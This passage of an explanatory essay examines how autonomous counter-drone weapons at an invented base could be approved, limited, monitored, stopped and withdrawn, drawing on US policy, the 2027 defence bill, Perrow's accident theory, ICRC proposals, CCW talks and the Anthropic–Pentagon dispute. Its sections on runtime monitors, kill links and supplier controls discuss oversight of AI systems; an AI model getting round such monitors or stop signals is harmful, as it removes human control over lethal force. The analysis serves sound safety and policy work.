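The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. At the base, this would prevent the supplier from making unannounced changes to the model. It would also prevent the supplier from switching off a faulty version remotely, so the base would need its own way to do so.

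### The Senate's draft and the state of the bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would put much of this into law. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an engagement. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would make the existing senior reviews a legal requirement and create the repository of failures and near misses.

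Manual control is a doubtful fail-safe for some weapons. Nobody at the base could steer an interceptor by hand at three drones arriving together, and switching back to manual control doesn't help if the operator's link is down. The requirement to record "logic" also needs interpretation, because a learned model has no list of reasons to save. A useful record would contain the alarm threshold, what the screen showed and what the operator did, as well as the sensor data, score and model version. Investigators could then run the same model on the same inputs and see whether it makes the same mistake.

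The committee's rules on autonomous weapons could change or disappear before the bill becomes law. The committee reported its bill on 16 June and the House passed its own on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), which released negotiated text on 8 December. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two still differ. But the House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, the kind of system the base has.

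### Limits and monitors in service

Approval should come with limits that the system enforces itself, because an operator under attack may forget a written rule. Each limit reduces the harm from a failure that nobody predicted, but each also has a cost:

| Limit | Setting at the base | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Fire only at objects within 2 km of the fence, and never towards the village | Drones can film from farther away |
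| Time | Fire automatically only at night, when the flying club is closed | Slower defence by day |
| Target type | Fire only at uncrewed aircraft under 25 kg | A larger attack drone needs a separate decision |
| Number | Launch three interceptors, then wait for an operator to renew permission | The fourth drone in an attack may get through |

The limit on the number of interceptors works even when the model is completely wrong. If an opponent released ten of the balloons that fool the camera, the system would waste at most three interceptors before someone had to check. Extending the area limit needs care. If the base is small, increasing the limit from 2 km to 4 km roughly quadruples the area the system covers, and perhaps the number of light aircraft at risk.

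A runtime monitor can enforce these limits and check for conditions that the testers did not cover. Its rules should be simple enough for an engineer to read, and it should run on a separate computer from the AI system so that one crash can't disable both. Before each launch, the base's monitor might check that visibility is above 2 km, the list of cleared flights is less than 10 seconds old, and no second aircraft is within 200 metres of the target.

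A monitor that disarms the system after too many alarms would work better if it counted only alarms that the radio detector fails to confirm, since a faulty camera model produces many of these and an ordinary attack should produce few. If it counted every alarm and had a limit of three a day, a real attack by three drones would disarm the system. A system that met its target would raise about ten alarms a month, nearly all of them real. If these came at random, three would fall on the same day less than twice a year, but drones often attack together, so it would probably happen more often.

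Over longer periods, the base can count false alarms that staff have confirmed by checking what the object was. At the target rate, it expects about 0.1 a month. Two or more in the same month would happen by chance only about once in 18 years, so that is a sensible trigger for investigation. If the false alarm rate had risen to ten times the target, this would happen in about one month in four. The base would therefore detect a large increase within months, but a doubling of the rate could go unnoticed for years.

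### Stopping when the link is lost

A stop button is useless if its signal can't reach the weapon. In a safer design, the launcher can fire only while it keeps receiving a permission signal from the control room, and an interceptor in flight diverts to empty ground if that signal stops for, say, three seconds. At 60 metres a second, the interceptor would travel 180 metres before starting to turn, so designers have to allow for that distance around aircraft and houses.

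If every interceptor turns away when it loses the signal, an opponent can protect an attack by jamming that signal. The designers could let an interceptor continue through a short loss of signal if its own sensor confirms that no larger aircraft is close to the target. They could also use a second link on a different frequency, or a cable to the launcher, which is hard to jam.

#### When stopping leaves people undefended

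A factory robot is usually safe when it stops, but a military base may not be safe if the system defending it stops. American bases already face a threat from drones. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) warns the defence secretary about the protection of domestic installations.

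The link to air traffic control is down for about 88 hours a year. If the system stopped firing during these outages, and 120 hostile drones a year arrived at random, an average of 1.2 a year would not be intercepted because of the rule. If one in twenty of these killed somebody, the rule would lead to about one death every 17 years. There would be more deaths if opponents learned to cut the link before attacking.

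Letting the system keep firing would lead to fewer expected deaths than stopping it, even at the higher estimate of the risk to light aircraft, 1 in 340 a year. But it would expose the flying instructor to a risk far above the agreed ceiling, to protect people who chose to work at a military base or at least get some benefit from its defences.

The base can avoid much of this conflict. The control tower can still reach pilots by radio when its data link to the base is down, so it could tell light aircraft to keep away until the link returned. The system could then keep firing with less danger to those aircraft, though a pilot with a broken radio would still be at risk. In wartime the authorities may already have closed the airspace. The safe response therefore depends on the situation, and the designers need to choose one for each failure instead of assuming that switching the system off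 is always best.

The same applies when the base discovers a fault that will take weeks to fix. It can disable automatic fire but let operators approve engagements, instead of switching everything off. If that is still too dangerous, it can disarm the interceptors and keep the radar and alarm running, so people at least have time to reach shelter.

### Reporting incidents and investigating harm

Most warnings come from events that harmed nobody. If the system meets its target and the operator catches 90% of its false alarms, the base will engage a harmless object about once in eight years and have a near miss about once a year. The base could learn from the near misses long before the first accident, but only if it records them, even though a false alarm that the operator rejected looks to the people in the control room like the system working properly.

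Reports should be quick to write, and people should be able to send them without fear of punishment. In American civil aviation, pilots send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An operator at the base who cancelled a launch at a light aircraft two seconds before impact should be able to report the incident without fear of an inquiry into why they approved the launch. Deliberate misconduct still needs a separate disciplinary process.

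The June memorandum shows how easily reporting can be left out. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from malfunctions, attacks and losses of performance, but none of its published instructions uses the term. A classified annex may use it.

Civilian harm is harder to detect than a near miss. If software labels a flying club as a launch site and an aircraft destroys it, the mission report may record a successful strike on a launch site. The force has no reason to investigate unless it accepts information from outside sources, such as families, hospitals, journalists and commercial satellite images. Someone other than the unit that fired should decide whether an allegation is credible.

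Investigators then need to preserve the evidence before routine updates overwrite it. They should keep the model version and the raw inputs, establish what each person saw and when, and trace every target record to its source. On the Vincennes, the tapes contradicted what the crew sincerely remembered. Publishing the findings lets other forces check for the same fault. The long wait for the Minab report has delayed other forces in checking how an old record could survive.

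#### What should trigger a withdrawal or a new review

The base should agree on its triggers before fielding, when nobody has an attack or a career to worry about:

| Event | Immediate response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags a light aircraft as hostile, even if an operator stops it | Withdraw automatic fire | Investigators find the cause and test a remedy |
| Two confirmed false alarms in a month | Require a second operator to approve launches | The rate on recent traffic is back within the limit |
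| An opponent repeats a trick that works | Add a check that doesn't rely on the fooled sensor | The opposing team fails to get past the new check |
| A new flight path opens nearby | Restrict the area of fire | Assessors recalculate the risk with the new traffic |
| Commanders want a new mission or site | Keep the existing limits | A new approval covers the change |

Senior officials should be able to override a trigger in an emergency, but they should have to sign for the decision. Otherwise the operators will bear the blame for a risk that someone else chose to take.

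### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Driverless taxis are a recent example of partial withdrawal. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

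The regulator acted on alarming behaviour without waiting for an injury, and restricted the cars only where the problem had appeared. It was right not to treat Waymo's good overall record as decisive, because the company's crash comparison covers city streets and is little guide to how the cars behave at a closed freeway. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by the end of November the company had issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix. A recall without a fix is still useful if people can learn from it which conditions to avoid.

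Weapons differ from driverless cars in two ways. The base may have no other defence if its system is restricted, whereas a passenger who can't take a driverless car on the freeway can go by another route. The armed forces also mostly regulate themselves. If the base's system had fired at a light aircraft and missed, no state agency would have had both the information and the authority to restrict it the next day. The nearest substitute is an official outside the commander's chain of command who receives the logs automatically and can withdraw permission for automatic fire.

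### How approval and monitoring go wrong

#### Waivers become routine

When there is an urgent military need, any of four senior officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the American senior reviews. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers. A Department of War memorandum (2026) on AI in general creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". On its face, the board's power could extend to the senior reviews, which exist only as department policy. If Congress wrote the reviews into law, as the Senate committee proposes, the board could not waive them.

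Some waivers are justified, since a base under attack can't wait 30 months for a clean test. A good waiver states what evidence is missing, imposes tighter limits until someone collects it, and expires on a fixed date. Reviewers should worry when a waiver has been renewed several times and nobody has collected any of the missing evidence.

Incentives can push officials towards approval. Vincent reports that Hegseth, in a November memorandum on counter-drone weapons, told officials to send their records of delays and denials to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Unless the task force also collects reports of false alarms and near misses, its records will make delays look harmful without showing the risks of quick approval. It would be well placed to collect these reports because, according to Vincent, an earlier version of the policy already had it storing shared hazard assessments and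 approved safety measures.

#### Near misses go unreported

A year without a near miss at one base proves little, because a system that only just met its target would have about a one-in-three chance of such a year. The chance of ten such bases all having none would be about 1 in 40,000, so if all ten reported none, either the systems would be far better than required or people would not be reporting near misses. An auditor can find out which by sampling rejected alarms from the logs and checking whether any involved a light aircraft.

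#### Updates count as minor

The Department of War also wants new commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release. A month of ordinary traffic at the base is far too little to show that a new version meets the target, though recordings from earlier trials would help to test a drone classifier. A new language model that summarises intelligence would need its own tests, which the team would have to repeat every time the model changed.

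Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose the base sends an update for full review only if it changes more than 2% of the labels on a fixed set of recordings, and each monthly update changes 1%. No update triggers a full review, but after a year the model could disagree with the approved version on as many as 12% of the recordings. Testers should compare every new version with the last one that had a full review, as well as with the one it replaces.

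## Whether risk assessment is enough

The commander at the invented base can set a limit on risk, order tests against that limit and withdraw permission to fire when something goes wrong. This assumes that people can estimate the risk well enough and that some level of risk is acceptable. Critics of autonomous weapons doubt one or both assumptions, and many want states to prohibit some of these weapons however careful the risk assessment.

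### The argument that accidents are unavoidable

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, used the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station to argue that some technologies will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. Two studies apply the argument to weapons: Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) and UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute. It has five premises:

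1. In a complex system, so many parts can affect one another that engineers cannot examine every combination.
2. Operators cannot see some of these interactions, or do not believe what they see.
3. In a tightly coupled system there is no slack, so one failure causes the next before anyone can step in.
4. Backups and automatic safeguards add parts, which create more interactions and make the system harder to understand.
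5. Over enough years of use, even a very unlikely combination of faults will occur.

Perrow concluded that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident that its designers did not foresee.

Arithmetic supports the claim about combinations. If the base's system has 200 components, there are 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Engineers who tested one combination an hour, day and night, would need more than two years to test the pairs and about 150 years to test the groups of three.

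More than three faults combined to cause the accident at Three Mile Island. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown it. Rising pressure then opened a relief valve, which stuck open, and its indicator failed too. According to Scharre, the automatic safeguards and the operators had reacted within 13 seconds, but neither dealt with the two valves. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes, in a control room with about 2,000 alarms.

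Backups can also fail together. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the main power, and the 40-foot waves it caused went over 30-foot walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. UNIDIR adds that people may take more risks when they believe a backup will catch their mistakes.

A small annual risk adds up over long use. If each of 100 bases had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one such accident over ten years would be 63%.

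#### What weapons add

The problem is worse between opponents, because neither side knows how the other's systems will react. Scharre compares this with the stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. An automated program had sold shares unusually quickly, and other trading programs reacted to the selling, though researchers dispute how much each cause contributed.

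Autonomous weapons that share software can also all make the same mistake at once. Suppose an unfamiliar weather balloon drifts past 100 bases, and each operator has a 1% chance of firing at it. On average one base fires, and if the operators err independently, the chance that ten or more fire is less than one in 10 million. Now suppose the same software makes the decision at every base, with a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it fire. The average is still one base, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fire. Scharre thinks autonomous weapons differ from those that need a person's approval mainly in this risk of mass failure, rather than in their everyday error rate.

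#### The reply from organisations with few accidents

Aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres do dangerous work with fewer accidents than one might expect. Researchers who study them believe that good design and management can make very hazardous technology extremely safe. These organisations worry constantly about small failures, train all the time and let people on the spot respond to surprises.

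UNIDIR doubts that the same methods will work for autonomous weapons, because armed forces have other goals that compete with safety. A commander may want radio silence to surprise the enemy, even though it stops operators from monitoring the weapon. Predictable weapons are safer for bystanders but easier for an opponent to defeat. An aircraft carrier's safety also depends on its crew's habits, and an autonomous weapon may be far from any crew when it goes wrong. Air traffic controllers soon learn when a procedure is failing because they handle real aircraft all day, but the users of a weapon that goes unused for years until a war have much less to learn from.

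A larger weakness in Perrow's argument is that an inevitable accident may still be rare or minor. Few people would ban airliners, for example, even though some will eventually crash. Scharre answers that nobody can reliably predict the rate of such accidents, so an assessor may not know whether to expect one in ten years or in ten thousand. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a very low estimate, but it doesn't show that the true rate is high.

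The Patriot shootdowns, which Scharre presents as accidents of this kind, are weaker support for the argument than they seem. The Tornado's crew died largely because of faults that people had found but not fixed. The second shootdown fits Perrow better because two sensible precautions combined to cause it, but even that combination was simple enough for someone to have checked beforehand.

Perrow thought that people must live with the risks of such systems, shut them down or radically redesign them. Redesign often means adding slack. After the 2010 crash, American regulators introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price falls too fast. On one day in August 2015 they tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that in war no outside body can stop both sides. Each side can still stop its own weapons, however, and the base's rule that an operator must renew permission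 after three interceptors is a circuit breaker. An autonomous weapon that roams for hours with many missiles and no radio link has no slack of this kind, so the argument for prohibiting it is much stronger.

### Whether tested weapons would spare civilians

Supporters of these weapons say critics should compare them with the alternative, a frightened or tired person with a less precise weapon, rather than with perfection. Lewis, in the 2018 study for CNA, and the U.S. government argue that well-tested systems could reduce civilian deaths. In a paper to the CCW's expert group that year, the government gave examples such as munitions that destroy themselves if they miss, software that warns commanders about nearby civilians, and more accurate guidance. Russia also told a meeting in September 2026 that such weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to a machine transcript in the United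 Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Supporters of a ban on a weapon that would save lives have to take into account the people who would die without it. But most of the American examples don't require a weapon to choose its own targets. A munition can destroy itself, and software can warn about a school, whether or not a person approves the attack. The case for letting the weapon choose is strongest where people are too slow to respond, as in defence against several missiles at once.

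A good average can also conceal the mass failures that worry Scharre. Suppose that human crews at 100 bases accidentally kill two bystanders a year between them. An autonomous system kills only one in ordinary use, but each year there is a 1-in-50 chance that a shared software fault kills 100:

Expected deaths a year = 1 + (100 ÷ 50) = 3

The autonomous system is worse on average, but there is an 82% chance that the fault won't appear in the first ten years. Without the fault, the system would seem twice as safe as the crews throughout that time. A government that relies on a good record therefore also needs to show what limits the harm from a fault that every copy shares.

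### A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC argues that existing law requires commanders to direct attacks at military targets and weigh the likely harm to civilians, which they cannot do if they don't know what the weapon will hit. Testing doesn't solve this if they can't predict from the results what the weapon will do where they mean to use it.

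One reply is that no weapon is fully predictable. Nobody knows exactly where an artillery shell will land, but gunners know the area in which nearly all shells fall. The base's learned model is predictable in the same limited way, since testers can estimate how often it mislabels birds without knowing which bird it will mislabel next. Limits outside the model also let the commander bound the harm, even if the model is badly wrong. For example, the launcher might reach only 2 km, be unable to point at the village and stop after three interceptors.

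Applying such a ban takes risk assessment, because somebody has to judge whether the weapon's effects are predictable enough for a given place and use. The same weapon might be predictable enough to use over an empty sea but not beside an airport. A state that wants the weapon may judge leniently, which is a good reason to add some bans that do not depend on anyone's judgment.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules, one of which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier can become protected in a moment by surrendering or being wounded, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine attacking people would not create a serious risk of breaking the law. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and criminals. Future software might recognise surrender better than a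 soldier can at night, as a supporter of these weapons could argue, but a test would have to cover people who surrender in unexpected ways and opponents who try to exploit whatever gesture the software accepts.

The other proposal would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It would exclude a civilian bus carrying troops, which may be a lawful target while it carries them but may be carrying commuters again by the time the weapon strikes. At the base, the rule would let the system fire autonomously at purpose-built attack drones, but an ordinary commercial drone with a grenade attached is arguably a target only because of its use. The system might therefore need an operator's approval before firing at the most common kind of attacker, though the rule would also protect a hobbyist's drone that had drifted over the fence.

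### Who may set the limit

Even a perfect estimate of risk doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard, Novelli, Floridi and Taddeo, 2025) proposes that governments and other interested groups decide this in an international forum. It acknowledges that it is hard to define which community is entitled to decide. For example, if a weapon on one side of a border can hit a village on the other, the villagers bear a risk that their own government never accepted.

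A forum of this kind could set a few general limits, such as the yearly risk that a weapon may impose in peacetime on someone across a border, and leave each state to show how it stays below them. Having the forum approve each weapon would be harder to justify, because it would be slow, states would be reluctant to disclose their weapons' error rates to rivals, and a state under attack will accept risks that a state at peace would not.

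#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the same question divided the Pentagon and one of its suppliers. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to power them. He added that the necessary safeguards didn't yet exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

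The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions. The next day, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other defence contractors.

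The two sides disagreed less about the weapons than about who should decide how the model is used. Anthropic did not call for a permanent ban, and the Pentagon said it did not want to use the model in the way Anthropic prohibited. Both sides had reasonable arguments. A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and a use can be lawful even though the model is too unreliable for it. But governments answer to voters and courts for how they use force, and a supplier that can veto a use might do so in the middle of a war.

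The base could handle such a disagreement by treating the supplier's restriction as a statement of the conditions in which the model works. The contract would specify what evidence would justify lifting the restriction, and an independent tester would judge whether that evidence existed. The White House memorandum of June 2026 protects agencies against a supplier that disables or alters a system, but it does not help a supplier that believes its product is unsafe for the task.

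### Whether "unintended" is the wrong word

Kgomosotho argued in 2025 that terms such as "unintended engagement" may weaken existing law. After an attack like the one in Minab, such terms draw attention to what the attackers intended rather than to whether they checked the target as the law requires. If reports then treat the attack as a technical failure, it may lead only to a software update when it should have led to a prosecution. The U.S. government's position that accidental harm to civilians does not in itself violate the law of war makes this confusion more likely.

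Engineers still need a word for these events that does not imply guilt. If every accidental attack were called a crime, operators would be slower to report near misses, and investigators would learn less. Air accident investigators work separately from prosecutors for much the same reason. An incident report at the base could record separately whether anyone intended the result and whether everyone took the precautions that the law required, so that "unintended" would refer only to the first.

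Critics of "unintended engagement" fear that new terms will remove duties, but governments also worry that new terms will add them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes the United States objecting in 2025 to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", on the grounds that it was a new term and not a requirement of the existing law of war.

### What states have agreed

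In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states agree that military AI should have well-defined uses and rigorous testing throughout its life, and that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not prohibit any weapons.

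The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts went into more detail. UNIDIR had complained in 2016 that talks under the treaty concentrated on legal responsibility and had hardly dealt with accidents. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers both, although states had agreed on it only provisionally. The table applies some of its provisions to the base:

| Provision in the draft | Strength | What it could mean at the base |
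|---|---|---|
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires | Prohibition | Show where interceptors can fall and how many the system can launch |
| Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | "Should" | Keep the 2 km radius, the night-time rule and the limit of three |
| Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters | "Should" | Do not let the model widen its list of targets as it learns |
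| Test, including with realistic simulations | "Should" | Simulate light aircraft, and run the system disarmed |
| Provide clear displays, instructions and training to reduce unintended engagements | "Should" | Show the age of the flight list, and plant errors for practice |
| Have ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law | "Must" | Keep the sensor data and the model version |

The provision on testing is worded more weakly than the prohibition that depends on it. A state can hardly know whether it can anticipate a learned model's effects without testing the model, so taking the prohibition seriously means treating testing as compulsory.

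#### The September 2026 report

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, and kill someone in doing so, without an operator intervening. Earlier drafts had required the parts to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the looser wording could cover sensors and software that merely might contribute to an attack, and could subject them to legal review. At the base, this might include the airspace feed from the control tower. Legal review would burden air traffic control, but an out-of-date feed is one thing that could cause the base to shoot down a light aircraft.

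According to a machine transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained shortly before the paragraph was adopted that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The base's system might therefore be covered when it fires by itself, because it can kill a pilot even though its purpose is to destroy drones. The chair also distinguished a particular group of targets that people have identified from a category within which the system chooses. An order to engage the three drones now on the screen would specify a group, while an order to engage any drone within 2 km would specify a category.

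States agree less than the word "consensus" suggests. In the same session, Turkey put on record that the text creates no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing law. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The ICRC had wanted the ban on targeting people added to the July draft. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report fell short of the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

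#### The November 2026 decision

The CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, was to decide whether to begin those negotiations. The legal news site Jurist reports that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the call for a binding protocol, and that campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Since the conference decides by consensus, either could block the proposal.

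In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes the last night as a supporter of a treaty. At about two in the morning, the text gave a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

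The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, whereas its previous mandate was limited to a set of elements of one. States will decide afterwards whether the instrument is binding. The new mandate doesn't require it to contain any prohibitions, and the states that most oppose binding rules can still veto them in 2028. The Swiss president of the conference called the new mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty.

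Løvold expects supporters of a treaty to pursue one outside the CCW. They could then include the bans that Russia and the United States resisted, but neither country would be bound unless it joined.
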